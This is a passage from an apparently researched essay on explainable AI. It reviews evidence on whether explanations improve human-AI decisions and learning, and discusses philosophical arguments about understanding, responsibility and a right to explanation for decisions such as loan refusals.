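Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI did together. They conclude that explanations don't affect performance, on average, and suggest that researchers may want to turn to other questions. This conclusion goes further than the evidence, because their results varied widely (*I*² was 97.7%) and they could easily have missed an effect as small as Haag's. They also pooled conditions with and without explanations from many different tasks, whereas Haag compared explained outputs with a control group in the same study.

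The effect of explanations might still depend on whether the AI is better than its users. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that the factors they studied affect one another, but say they had too few studies to test this.

### Learning whether the output was right

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, interpret the same 370 effect sizes more optimistically. They point out that most participants never learned which of their answers were correct. Only ten of the 74 papers included conditions with outcome feedback, which tells people the right answer, usually after each case.

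Among conditions with explanations, those with outcome feedback had much better results. The results again compare people working with AI against whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

| Conditions with explanations | Effect sizes | Average *g* | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| With outcome feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |
| Without outcome feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |

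The difference between the rows is about 0.6, with an interval from 0 to 0.94. In conditions without explanations, Berger and colleagues found no clear evidence that feedback mattered. They think that feedback lets people learn when an AI system is reliable, and that explanations give people something to learn from. For example, a dermatologist who learns that the system was wrong about a lesion can look at the outline again and remember what was odd about it. If she never gets the result, she can't tell which odd outlines suggest that the system is wrong.

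This is plausible, but Berger and colleagues warn that their evidence is correlational. None of the papers randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not, so the experiments with feedback may have differed in other ways. Berger and colleagues repeated the analysis 12 times, each time allowing for another factor from the original study, and the effects kept the same direction. This makes some alternative explanations less likely, but it can't rule out differences that nobody recorded.

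The 24 effect sizes also come from only four papers, according to the list in Berger and colleagues' supplement. Two of the papers, by Alufaisan and colleagues and by Bansal, Wu and colleagues, did not find that explanations improved accuracy beyond what people achieved with the AI's output alone or with its output and confidence. In the experiments by Bansal, Wu and colleagues, people and AI could do better together than apart because they were about equally accurate and made different mistakes. The table can therefore show a positive figure even when the explanations contributed nothing. Researchers need to assign both explanations and feedback at random to find out whether they work better together.

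Feedback is also harder to provide in a clinic than in an experiment, because doctors don't biopsy a lesion that they and the system both judge to be a mole. Berger and colleagues acknowledge that delayed or unreliable feedback makes learning harder.

### What participants were told

Many experiments withhold information that participants need to make good decisions. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024) examined 46 studies of AI support published between 2018 and 2021. In 39 of these, people made uncertain judgements that had right answers, and all 39 drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions, such as overreliance. Only ten of the 39 gave participants in at least one condition enough information to work out the best decision.

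In one of their examples, people in an imagined experiment use a model that predicts delays to decide whether to book flights. In a simplified version, participants know that the model correctly classifies 80% of late flights and 80% of punctual ones, but not how many flights run late. A warning is right 80% of the time if half of flights run late, but only about 31% of the time if one in ten does. A participant who doesn't know which is true can't tell whether to act on a warning. If she acts on one and the flight leaves on time, it is unfair to say she relied on the model too much.

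Incentives were often unclear too. Fourteen of the 39 studies paid participants a flat fee, and only seven consistently rewarded participants by the same scoring rule used to judge them. Some studies gave participants a model's test accuracy, then showed them cases on which its accuracy was different. Participants who trusted the stated figure would look biased, even though they had done what the instructions implied.

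This criticism weakens claims about overreliance more than it weakens Haag's average. Hullman and colleagues accept that an experiment that randomly assigns people to different kinds of support can show that one kind led to more correct answers than another, but it can't show that people decided badly given what they knew.

When people aren't told how accurate a system is, it is harder to predict how well its explanations would work elsewhere. They may treat the explanations as a sign of quality, and the explanations may help them less once they know the accuracy. In Lai and Tan's experiment with hotel reviews, a single sentence about the system's accuracy helped people slightly more than heat maps did.

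### Highly accurate systems

None of these analyses shows how the effect of explanations changes as systems become more accurate. Haag couldn't test this because most studies either didn't report the relevant figures or were too similar to one another. Researchers often use systems that are about as accurate as their participants, as in the experiments with beer reviews and mazes. That makes complementary performance easier to achieve, but such experiments provide little evidence about a system that is right 99% of the time when its users are right 80% of the time.

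Haag's average is also hard to apply to such systems, because *g* depends on how much people's scores vary. Suppose everyone in an experiment is equally skilled and judges 30 cases, so that scores differ only by chance. If explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 71%, *g* is 0.12. If they raise it from 98% to 99%, *g* is about 0.45, because scores near the top vary much less. Starting from 98%, an effect of 0.09 would raise accuracy by only about 0.2 percentage points.

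Even a gain that small could be important if it prevented the worst mistakes. In the preprint of their study, Vaccaro and colleagues note that most experiments report a single accuracy figure, although a rare error in radiology can have very serious consequences. They suggest measures that weight errors by how serious they are. An explanation that helped doctors find one more melanoma but also led to one more needless biopsy would leave accuracy unchanged, so it would not count as an improvement in Haag's analysis.

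Most experiments are too short to show whether explanations help users notice the errors of a very accurate system. Participants in the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues collected typically judged about 30 cases. They would see about six errors from a system that is 80% accurate, but about three quarters of them would see none from a system that is 99% accurate. Researchers can add errors, but this lowers the system's accuracy on the cases participants see and may make them more suspicious than they would be at work.

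The participants ranged from online workers and students to doctors. Professionals might use explanations better, but the evidence is mixed. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* reviews 13 studies of explanations and clinical performance. Five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found a decline. In one experiment described in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy alone, 87.7% with an AI system and 88.5% with explanations as well. The increase from adding explanations was not statistically significant. Dermatologists in the 2025 study by Chanda and colleagues gained more from explanations, improving from 79.9% with the output alone to 82.7%, but 20 of the 76 did worse. Haag's analysis excludes experiments like these two,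 in which the same people work under several conditions, because practice can affect the later results.

Most of the pooled experiments also predate current language models, which can explain their answers in fluent prose. Three experiments from 2026 provide little evidence that written explanations work much better. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations increased how often people relied on AI advice appropriately by 2 to 4 percentage points, but there was no evidence that people got better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations led people to rely on the AI more, largely when it was wrong, and didn't improve their accuracy. Participants in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) were right 49.8% of the time after seeing the AI's answer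 and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation, although they knew that the AI had been right about 76% of the time.

All 370 effect sizes in Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis come from laboratory or online experiments, and Berger and colleagues found that 332 of them come from single-session studies. A dermatologist who uses the same system for years has far more time to learn what its explanations mean, or to stop reading them.

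## Understanding, learning and changed conditions

Most experiments on explanations measure only the decision a user makes while viewing the explanation. But an explanation might be worth having even if it doesn't change that decision. A dermatologist who removes a melanoma on an AI system's advice might have done so without the heat map explaining that advice. The heat map may still help her understand something new, which could be good in itself or help a later patient.

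### The system and the disease

An explanation can teach a user about the AI system or about melanoma, and the two are easy to confuse. A heat map showing that the classifier responds to surgical ink teaches her about the classifier but nothing about cancer. If she reads on the screen that thick branched lines are a sign of melanoma, she learns a fact about cancer that remains true even if the lines had no influence on the output.

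*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) uses three functions to distinguish understanding a model from learning about its subject. For a model that detects cancer from photographs, *f* is the real relation between photographs and cancer, *h* is the relation the model has learned, and *p* is the explanation's simplified version of *h*. A user understands the model better if *p* is close to *h*. She learns about cancer only if *h* is also close to *f* in the respect that the explanation describes. High accuracy shows that *h* and *f* usually give the same answers on the tested cases, but they can do so for different reasons. One image classifier reliably distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, because the photographs of wolves happened to contain snow. An explanation that pointed to the snow described the classifier correctly but would have taught users little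 about wolves.

The gap can remain even when the classifier works sensibly. Suppose the lighting varies between photographs, and a melanoma classifier corrects for this by comparing the lesion with the healthy skin beside it. Healthy skin contains no sign of cancer, but the classifier uses it, so a faithful heat map marks it. A doctor who then looked for melanoma in healthy skin would be misunderstanding the disease because of a correct explanation of the classifier. *Feature salience* (2026) describes this as a general problem with feature attribution, which systematically gives weight to such features. It argues that many of the things people want from explanations require causal knowledge that current attribution methods can't provide.

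Counterfactuals have the same limit. Editing the photograph to make the lesion all one colour might change the output to "nevus", but wouldn't make the lesion harmless. Correct written reasons and similar cases with biopsy results can teach a doctor about the disease, even if they don't describe how the system works.

Oh thinks explanations can also help researchers learn about the subject the system is used to study. If a model relies on an unexpected feature, researchers can treat this as a hypothesis about biology and test it. This seems right for research, where a false lead wastes some laboratory time. A doctor with a minute per patient can't run the test, and until somebody does, she has only a guess about the disease. Oh also defends only explanation methods that do better than random attribution, which many popular ones failed to do in a 2024 study.

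### Simplified explanations and rationalization

Researchers also disagree about whether ordinary explanations help anyone understand the system. Many explanations come from a second, simpler model that approximates the first. Critics call them rationalizations, like the reasons people invent for choices they made on other grounds. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, quotes an earlier claim by Babic and colleagues that such explanations provide only "ersatz understanding", a false impression of knowing how the system works.

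Fleisher's main example is a method called LIME. To explain one output, LIME makes many altered copies of the input, for instance by greying out parts of a photograph or changing the salary on a loan application. It runs the AI system on each copy and fits a simple linear formula to the results, giving the most weight to copies most like the original input. The features that matter most in this formula become the explanation.

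Suppose, for example, that a system calculates a risk score of *d*² from a lesion's diameter *d* in millimetres. Near 3 mm, the straight line 6*d* − 9 closely matches the score, although the system never calculates that line. At 3.1 mm the line gives 9.6 and the system gives 9.61, but at 10 mm the line gives 51 and the system gives 100. The line is therefore a good guide to how small changes in a 3 mm lesion's diameter would affect its score, but a bad guide to the effect of large changes.

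Fleisher states the rationalization objection as an argument with three premises:

1. The explanation model doesn't compute the same function as the original system.
2. It doesn't match the original system's outputs perfectly.
3. A model with both of these faults probably doesn't provide a significant degree of understanding.

If all three are true, explanations of this kind probably don't help anyone understand the system to a significant degree. Fleisher accepts the first two. Páez, in *Axe the X in XAI*, quotes Cynthia Rudin's reason for thinking that they have to be true: a simple model that matched the original perfectly would make the original unnecessary. (This applies to a model that imitates the whole system. A complete account of one output could be entirely true and still be no substitute for the system when the next patient arrives.)

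Fleisher rejects the third premise because scientists learn a great deal from models they know to be false. The ideal gas law, *PV* = *nRT*, relates a gas's pressure and volume to its amount and temperature. It treats molecules as though they took up almost no space and didn't attract one another. No real molecules are like this, but a student who learns the law understands gases better. To explain why vampire bats share food, biologists use a model that is even further from the truth, in which bats meet in pairs, reproduce asexually and belong to an infinite population. By leaving out so much, the model shows clearly how sharing can be beneficial in the long run.

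Falsehoods that help people understand in this way are called idealizations, and Fleisher argues that LIME's falsehoods can be idealizations too. A linear formula is simple enough to follow. Greying out part of a picture marks it as making no important difference. Considering only small changes leaves out some real influences, but a rejected loan applicant is more likely to manage a slight increase in income than a transformation of her finances.

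This is a good answer to the claim that a false explanation can never provide understanding, but it is less reassuring about the explanations doctors actually see. Physicists know under what conditions the gas law fails, and they don't take its description of molecules literally. A doctor looking at a greyed-out patch may well believe that the system didn't use it, and the screen probably won't show her how large a change would make the explanation wrong. A LIME output could therefore mislead a dermatologist who doesn't know its limits, even if it could help a developer who does. Fleisher acknowledges that different methods often disagree about which features mattered for the same output, and that successful uses may currently be rare.

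Fleisher also ties understanding to ability, holding that someone understands why a thing happened if she accepts an explanation of the causal patterns behind it and can use that information. Páez likewise judges whether people understand a system by how successfully they use it. But success at one task doesn't guarantee success at another. In the experiment on New York apartments, the short formula helped people predict the model's estimates, but seeing a formula made them worse at correcting the model's large mistakes.

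### Valuable for itself or for later decisions

Suppose an explanation does help the dermatologist understand something, but she sees it after she has correctly decided to remove the melanoma, and she is about to retire and will never diagnose another patient. The explanation can't improve her decisions. If she is still better off for understanding, then understanding is valuable for its own sake, as some philosophers think.

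The swamping argument's second premise, that an explanation has value only as a means to a correct decision, would then be false, because the explanation would also be a means to understanding, which a correct decision doesn't give her. But this is more convincing for understanding melanoma than for understanding the quirks of one version of a classifier that the clinic will replace next year, and heat maps mostly teach those quirks. A hospital might also reasonably object that it bought the system to treat patients, not to enrich its doctors' lives.

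If understanding is valuable only because it improves later decisions, the swamping argument can still be right about today's patient but not about the doctor's later ones, as with Goldman and Olsson's driver at the second fork. Suppose the doctor will make *N* later decisions without the system, and explanations change her accuracy in those decisions by *g*. They are then worth

*N* × *g*

extra correct decisions. If she sees 2,000 lesions a year, the system is unavailable for 5% of them, and she has become three percentage points more accurate by herself, she makes 100 × 0.03 = 3 more correct decisions a year.

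If the system is always available and she always follows it, *N* is zero and her new skill makes no difference to her patients. If working with the system makes her own judgement worse, *g* is negative. The calculation leaves out cases where she has the system but needs her own judgement to notice its errors. Someone who values understanding for its results therefore needs evidence that people learn from explanations and remember what they learned.

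### Learning with and without a recommendation

Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, tested whether people learn from explanations while using AI to make decisions. Participants saw pictures of two meals and chose the one with more fat, protein, fibre or carbohydrate. Each question depended on one fact, such as avocados being a significant source of fat, and each fact came up in three questions. The first measured what participants already knew, the second came with some kind of help, and the third tested what they had learned. The help came from a simulated AI system that was always right, though participants were told only that it was right most of the time.

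The researchers measured improvement as a share of the improvement that was possible:

*c* = (later score − first score) / (1 − first score).

Someone who rose from 50% to 67% would score 0.34. When people got worse, the researchers divided the change by the first score instead. For comparison, the same people answered questions about other facts without AI help and afterwards learned only whether each answer was correct.

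| AI help on the second question | Improvement with the help | Improvement later, without it | Later improvement on facts with no AI help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation | 0.341 | 0.206 | 0.189 |
| Own answer first, then recommendation and explanation | 0.391 | 0.121 | 0.157 |
| Explanation only | 0.422 | 0.342 | 0.138 |

Each row comes from a separate experiment with between 221 and 268 people. All three kinds of help improved the immediate decision. Only the explanation without a recommendation led to significantly more learning than no AI help, and the researchers replicated this result with new participants.

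The experiment in the top row comes close to the situation the swamping argument describes. Every output was correct and came with a true and relevant explanation, but people learned no more than they did without AI. In the explanation-only version, a participant might read that avocados are high in fat and have to work out for herself which meal that favoured. Gajos and Mamykina think this made her process the explanation more carefully. They cite an earlier study of navigation aids, in which people who saw their position on a map found their way equally well with or without arrows showing where to turn, but learned more about the area without the arrows.

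The middle row is more surprising, because people had to think about the question before they saw the AI's answer. In the same experiment, people learned much more (0.354) when they gave an answer, found out whether it was right and then read an explanation. Perhaps people study an explanation more closely when they know they have made a mistake than when they only see that an AI system's answer differs from theirs. Gajos and Mamykina also suggest people may have paid more attention to explanations that seemed to come from human experts.

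The test typically took about six minutes, so it can't show whether participants remembered the facts a week later. Arrows on the screen pointed to the explanation in the explanation-only version and to the recommended answer in the others, which may have affected what people read. None of the experiments included a recommendation without an explanation, so they don't measure what the explanation added to the recommendation.

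The explanations were also unusually helpful, because they were facts about food that almost gave away the answer. A dermatologist given a heat map without a diagnosis would have far more to work out. If the system had sometimes been wrong, people who had to reason from its explanations might have learned falsehoods just as thoroughly. People who enjoy effortful thinking learned more from the explanations alone (0.388) than people who don't (0.255).

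### What four grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Experts may be more willing to put in the effort. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to teach top chess players ideas that people didn't already have. AlphaZero is a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. The researchers searched its internal activity for patterns that explained why it preferred one line of play to another. They kept those that helped another AI system play better and contained information missing from human games.

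Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, first tried to solve positions that illustrated these concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's continuations in the same positions, and finally tried new positions based on the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying AlphaZero's play | Solved afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
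| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the grandmasters went from 13 of 52 positions correct to 24 of 51. Performance improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. With so few players and no comparison group, the cause is uncertain. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the grandmasters may simply have learned to look for strange moves, although players at this level do that routinely.

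In one position, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero sent the bishop further forward, provoked Black into advancing a pawn in front of the king, and then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The advanced pawn weakens Black's king enough for White to give up the queen a few moves later and come out ahead. Without that weakness, White would be losing. A player who copied the bishop move would reach the same position as one who understood it, but only the player who understood it would know to look for similar weaknesses in other games.

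This is knowledge of chess and not just of AlphaZero. It came from worked examples, since the researchers gave no verbal explanations. They can't say exactly what the positions for this concept have in common. The grandmaster who studied it went from solving none of four positions to solving two of four, so if the improvement was real, it may have been a skill that nobody can yet put into words. Fleisher's definition ties understanding to accepting an explanation, so this skill might not count as understanding, but it would still help the grandmaster play.

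### What remains when the help is gone

Unlike the grandmasters, who had set aside time to study, people who use AI to get work done usually want the answer. In a February 2026 interview with The Atlantic, the mathematician Terence Tao compared AI tools to a helicopter that drops people at their destination, so that they miss "all the benefits of the journey itself". He was talking about mathematical problems, and he thinks the solution is only part of the value of solving one. People can learn how a solution works from an explanation, but reading it gives them little practice at finding solutions themselves.

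Recent experiments support Tao's worry. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026) describes a randomised study by Bastani and colleagues in which secondary-school students practised mathematics. Those who used an unrestricted chatbot did worse on a later exam, taken without it, than those who had practised without one. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm. In another experiment, by Wiles and colleagues, management consultants did data-science tasks better with GPT-4, but afterwards they knew no more than consultants who had used ordinary online resources. They may still have learned something, since the comparison group could learn from those resources too.

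*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) includes an experiment with 585 participants. The 308 who had AI help solved more problems while they had it. After the researchers took it away, this group solved an average of 71% of the last three problems, a smaller share than participants who had never had help.

In the logic-puzzle experiment of *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people asked for AI help more often when requests cost less, and those who asked did worse once the help was gone. This gap may be partly because people who are worse at puzzles ask for more help. But skill was more closely related to how much reasoning people still did themselves than to how often they asked. This fits the results with the meals and the mathematics hints, where people learned more or lost less when the AI left them something to work out.

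None of these newer studies isolates the effect of adding an explanation to an answer. They suggest that a clinic that wants to teach its doctors should sometimes withhold the system's diagnosis. That would be a poor way to treat patients if the system is much better than the doctors. The clinic could avoid this conflict by teaching with old photographs that have known biopsy results. Doctors would see the highlighted features, make their own diagnosis and then find out whether they were right.

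### When the system stops being accurate

Understanding the system itself could become useful when conditions change. The wolf classifier was usually right on photographs like those used to train it, so learning that it used snow to identify wolves would have improved few decisions. But a user who had learned this would know not to rely on the classifier for a picture of a husky in the snow.

The same could happen in a clinic that buys a new camera. If its melanoma system's accuracy falls from 95% to 75%, the system makes 20 more errors per 100 lesions until somebody notices, and missed melanomas can stay hidden for a long time. If the system's heat maps began to mark the edge of the photograph, a doctor might become suspicious on the first day.

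It is unclear how often users notice such signs. *What Lies Beneath?* (2023) cites earlier work, done in controlled settings, in which people detected subtle changes in a system's behaviour mainly when they had explanations. Without such cues, people can badly misjudge when to rely on a system. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022) reports Chiang and Yin's finding that people relied on an AI model more when its data differed from its training data, even though it performed worse on such data.

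A long run of correct answers may make such changes harder to notice. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) summarises his own research on different forms of AI assistance. Over time, people came to rely more on systems that gave direct answers than on those that supported their own deliberation. This reliance made them less able to spot even obvious errors when the guidance later became wrong. On this account, an accurate system that only gives answers can leave its users less prepared for when it fails, although their decisions with it until then were as good as they could have been.

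Reading an explanation is not the same as deliberating, and explanations can also encourage reliance. *(Over)Trusting AI Recommendations* (2024) reports an experiment in which 90 people solved traffic-route problems with an AI system that either gave reasons for its recommendations or didn't. People behaved more complacently when the system gave reasons. A doctor who has read 500 sensible explanations from an accurate system may feel that she understands it and stop reading them, and then she would miss the heat map moving to the edge of the photograph.

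Spatola recommends testing whether people can still detect failures after they have used a system for a long time. A clinic could do this by occasionally showing its doctors old photographs with deliberately wrong outputs. If it had given explanations to only half of the doctors, chosen at random, it could also find out whether months of reading explanations had made those doctors better or worse at catching the errors.

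## Responsibility for decisions and the ability to contest them

A patient whose melanoma goes untreated may want someone to answer for the mistake, not just an accuracy figure. A rejected loan applicant may want a chance to dispute the decision, even if the lender was right. Several philosophers argue that people need explanations for these purposes, whether or not explanations make decisions more accurate.

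### Someone to answer for the decision

In *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022) imagine a hiring manager, Herbert, who rejects a Black applicant called April because an AI system recommended it. The system is biased against Black women, but it has official accreditation and Herbert justifiably believes it is fair. The rejection wrongs April, yet there may be nobody to blame for it. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. The argument that explanations can close it has four premises:

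1. When an important decision wrongs someone, there should be a person who is responsible for it.
2. Often, only a human who makes the final decision could be that person.
3. People are responsible for an action only if they are in a position to know what they are doing.
4. Users often aren't in that position unless they know the system's reasons for its recommendation.

If all four are true, users often need to know the system's reasons.

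A person is responsible, in this sense, if others could appropriately praise or blame them. Baum and colleagues give two arguments for the first premise. People who expect blame for bad decisions have an incentive to take care. Justice also seems to require that April, unlike the victim of a natural disaster, can demand an apology from somebody.

The second premise rules out blaming the developers instead. So many people contribute to an AI system that it can be hard to say who caused a particular error, and perhaps none of them could have foreseen it. They may even have built the least biased system possible. In that case they did nothing wrong, but the system still treated April unfairly.

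To support the third premise, Baum and colleagues describe someone who turns on a light and, through a freak accident, electrocutes her neighbour. She is responsible for turning on the light but not for the electrocution. Herbert likewise knows that he is rejecting April, but not that he is discriminating against her. If an explanation listed her university, hobbies and postcode, he might notice that the university was historically Black and become suspicious.

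The fourth premise is most convincing when the user and the system disagree. Suppose Herbert ranks April among the top three candidates and the system doesn't. The system may be biased, or it may have detected that people with April's qualifications soon leave for better jobs. Herbert can't tell which, and Baum and colleagues think this makes his choice arbitrary whether or not he follows the system. He avoids this problem when he and the system agree, but then its advice doesn't change his decision.

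They also argue that some kinds of explanation would help Herbert less than others. Suppose April's mother bribed Yale to admit her, and Herbert learns from a counterfactual explanation that the system would have recommended April without the bribe. He still doesn't know whether the system counted the bribe against her or merely ignored her degree because of it, and he might agree with only one of these.

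### Relying knowingly on an opaque system

A dermatologist with a well-tested system is in a better position than Herbert. Suppose she knows that the system judges 95% of lesions correctly and that she judges 80% correctly. If their mistakes are unrelated, they disagree on 23 of every 100 lesions, and the system is right on 19 of those. She has good reason to follow it in most disagreements, even if she doesn't know why it reached its answer.

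Baum and colleagues concede in a footnote that a known track record can make the choice less arbitrary. They reply that the person and the system may have equally good records, and that a record may be hard to establish for tasks such as hiring. Both replies are fair, but they leave this part of the argument weakest for systems known to be much more accurate than their users.

The dermatologist also seems to be responsible for relying on the system. She knows roughly how often it is wrong, just as a doctor who prescribes a drug knows that a few patients will react badly. If the risk was reasonable, she isn't to blame when one of the five errors turns out to be a melanoma, but she would be to blame for using the system on palms and soles, where nobody had tested it. Da Silva similarly argues in *Explainability, Public Reason, and Medical Artificial Intelligence* that healthcare providers should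 be legally liable for using a tool on patient groups for whom nobody has validated it, whether or not anyone understands how it works.

This still leaves nobody to blame when a reasonable risk turns out badly. An explanation would change that only if it contained a sign of the error and the doctor ignored it. Baum and colleagues accept that some responsibility gaps may be worth leaving open, for example if self-driving cars prove clearly safer than human drivers and there is no time to give the driver an explanation and hand over control.

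Discrimination is harder to deal with, because an accuracy figure doesn't show whether a system treats people fairly. A system can discriminate even when its output is correct. Suppose it correctly predicts that a woman would default on a loan, but makes the prediction because of her race. A loan officer who follows this output takes part in discrimination without knowing it. Comparing results for different groups could reveal the problem, but Baum and colleagues point out that developers often lack data on protected characteristics such as sexual orientation.

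### A loan refused correctly

Now suppose race played no part. A woman applies for a $10,000 loan, an accurate system predicts that she will default, and the loan officer follows it. The lender writes to tell her that it has declined her application, but gives no reason. The prediction is correct, because her credit card debts are so large that she would have missed payments within months. By the standard of the swamping argument, nothing is wrong with this decision.

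Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, would say that the applicant lacks the means for informed self-advocacy. Informed self-advocacy is a person's ability to represent her interests to decision-makers, plan her life around their rules, and hold them to account for mistakes and unfairness. Vredenburgh's extreme example is Josef K. in Kafka's *The Trial*, whom the authorities execute without telling him the charge. He can't defend himself without knowing the charge, and he couldn't have avoided the punishment by obeying rules he didn't know.

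The applicant's situation is much less serious, but she has some of the same problems. She doesn't know that the refusal was correct, so she can't tell whether to appeal or accept it. She may also spend the next year looking for a better-paid job when paying off her credit cards would have helped more. The information she needs depends on what she wants to do.

| What the applicant wants to do | Information that would help |
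|---|---|
| Correct a mistake about her income or debts | The data the lender used |
| Apply successfully next year | The lender's rules and what makes borrowers more likely to repay |
| Argue that the lender weighed the facts wrongly | The reasons for this particular refusal |
| Find out whether the lender treats people like her fairly | Approval and error rates for different groups |
| Object to the lender's rules | The rules and the lender's case for them |

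An applicant clearly needs an explanation of the output only to argue that the lender weighed the facts wrongly. Vredenburgh's own proposal is mostly about rules. Decision-makers would state the relevant rules in general terms, say why those rules are appropriate, and describe what tends to cause the outcomes they care about, such as repayment. The lender might tell the applicant that it avoids lending to people whose debts are high relative to their income, because they often default, and that paying off existing debt makes a new loan easier to repay.

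This differs from telling her what would change the output. If the system used postcodes, moving house might get her the loan without making her better able to repay it. Paying off her credit cards would make her a better borrower but might not change the system's output. Vredenburgh allows lenders to describe a complex system by a simpler set of rules, and those rules could be inaccurate for an unusual case. An applicant who followed them for a year and was still refused would have good reason to complain.

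On Vredenburgh's account, a right must protect an important and widespread interest from a real threat, do so better than the alternatives, and impose only a tolerable burden. The account therefore doesn't give people a right to every explanation they would find useful. It applies to institutions that people can't realistically avoid, including private ones that control important goods. Lending seems to qualify, since an applicant who avoids one lender may still need credit from another.

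People can sometimes contest a decision using evidence of unfairness, without an explanation of the decision. Vredenburgh considers the case of Kyle Behm, who applied for several low-skill jobs that required personality tests and was rejected each time. He learned from a friend that he had scored "red", the lowest result, and his father, a retired lawyer, used this evidence to file a discrimination complaint. But most applicants don't have a lawyer in the family, and without knowing why an employer thinks a test score matters, they may not see that there is anything to object to.

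In *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, Lazar uses the term "Automatic Authorities" for automated systems used to exercise power over people by determining what they may know, what they may have and what their options are. Both companies and governments use these systems. Lazar argues that such power must be legitimate as well as beneficial, and that reasonably competent members of a community must be able to tell whether those who govern them do so legitimately. He concludes that decision-makers owe community members explanations.

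A lender's power could be legitimate even if its customers couldn't confirm it, so the applicant's ignorance doesn't show that the lender wronged her. But Lazar's argument gives her a reason to object to having to take the lender's word that its power is legitimate. The argument supports publishing the lender's rules and submitting them to outside scrutiny more directly than it supports explaining each output. A list of the features that most affected her result wouldn't show her who authorised the rules or whether anyone could overturn them.

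Buijsman reviews both arguments alongside others based on autonomy and dignity. He cites Denise Meyerson and Catriona Mackenzie, who argue that defendants should have the chance to speak and present evidence even when a court could reach the right verdict without it. Jongepier and Keymolen (2022), in *Explanation and Agency*, base a right to explanation on people's ability to deliberate about choices that significantly affect them.

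Not everyone accepts a general right of this kind. A 2025 summary by the research group MINT describes *No right to an explanation*, in which Brett Karlan and Henrik Kugelberg argue that such a right is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted. The applicant's case partly supports them, since an explanation of the output would serve only some of her purposes. (Lawyers also disagree about whether European data protection law already contains such a right.)

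### What moved the system and what justifies the refusal

Robbins agrees that a loan officer needs reasons to endorse or reject a refusal, because the output is hard to check independently. But he argues that methods such as LIME, which fits a simpler model to the system's behaviour, cannot supply those reasons. He compares using these methods to asking an outside committee to guess why a hiring committee chose someone, using only the applications and the result. The system might also be relying on a combination of features that nobody would recognise as a proxy for race. He concludes that organisations should avoid opaque models wherever they need to understand the decision.

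The comparison is a little unfair to these methods, because a bank can rerun its system on thousands of altered applications, which nobody could do with a hiring committee. If the output changes whenever the applicant's debts fall below a certain level, that is good evidence her debts mattered. Zerilli argues in *Explaining machine learning decisions* that an explanation that tracks a system's behaviour in this way can often be enough to judge whether a decision is justified, if it also gives ordinary human reasons. People can predict a chess computer's moves by assuming that it wants to win, without studying its circuits. But the bank's experiment wouldn't rule out a hidden proxy for race, so Robbins is right that a sensible explanation can't guarantee a fair system.

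Babic and colleagues think organisations owe decision subjects the reasons that justify a decision (normative reasons), whereas researchers have been looking for the reasons that led the system to make it (motivating reasons). In their example, a man who suspects he has an infectious disease donates blood to get a free test. The free test is his motivating reason, but it isn't a good normative reason, because his doctor could have tested him without putting anyone else at risk. They also argue that methods like LIME, which are meant to reveal a system's motivating reasons, usually fail to do so.

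The lender could justify refusing the loan by showing that people with similar debts usually default and end up worse off. Babic and colleagues think people should write such justifications, because deciding what counts as a good reason takes moral judgement. Having to justify refusals could make the lender reconsider its rules and give outsiders something to challenge. A justification could also show respect for the applicant, though Babic and colleagues warn that organisations can use justifications merely to placate people.

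This seems right for the applicant with large debts. It works less well if the system refused her because of her race. The lender could still cite her debts, which would show why she shouldn't get the loan but hide the discrimination. Babic and colleagues recognise a similar exception in law, where an appeal judge would care about evidence that the trial judge had taken a bribe. So when someone suspects discrimination, what caused the system's decision matters. The lender could check whether the system treats otherwise similar applicants of different races alike.

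Baum and colleagues want motivating reasons for a different purpose, which is to help Herbert resolve his disagreement with the system. He already knows some good reasons for hiring April, so he needs to know whether the system used different facts or weighed the same facts differently. Similarly, the loan officer may need to know what led the system to refuse the loan, while the applicant mostly needs to know what justifies the refusal.

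### Reviewing the system instead

Da Silva argues, in reply to Jocelyn Maclure, that institutions can justify using opaque medical AI without explaining how it works. Maclure relies on Rawls's idea of public reason, which holds that people who exercise political power must justify their decisions with reasons that others could reasonably accept. Maclure concludes that organisations should have a legal duty to explain algorithmic decisions that affect people's well-being, rights and opportunities.

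According to Da Silva, medicine already meets the standard of public reason in other ways. Clinical trials, ethics boards, safety regulators and professional guidelines provide reasons for using a treatment, and people can examine and challenge those reasons. Under a widely used framework for rationing healthcare, decisions must be public and rest on relevant reasons, people must be able to appeal them, and regulation must guarantee that these conditions are met. None of these conditions requires anyone to know how a treatment works.

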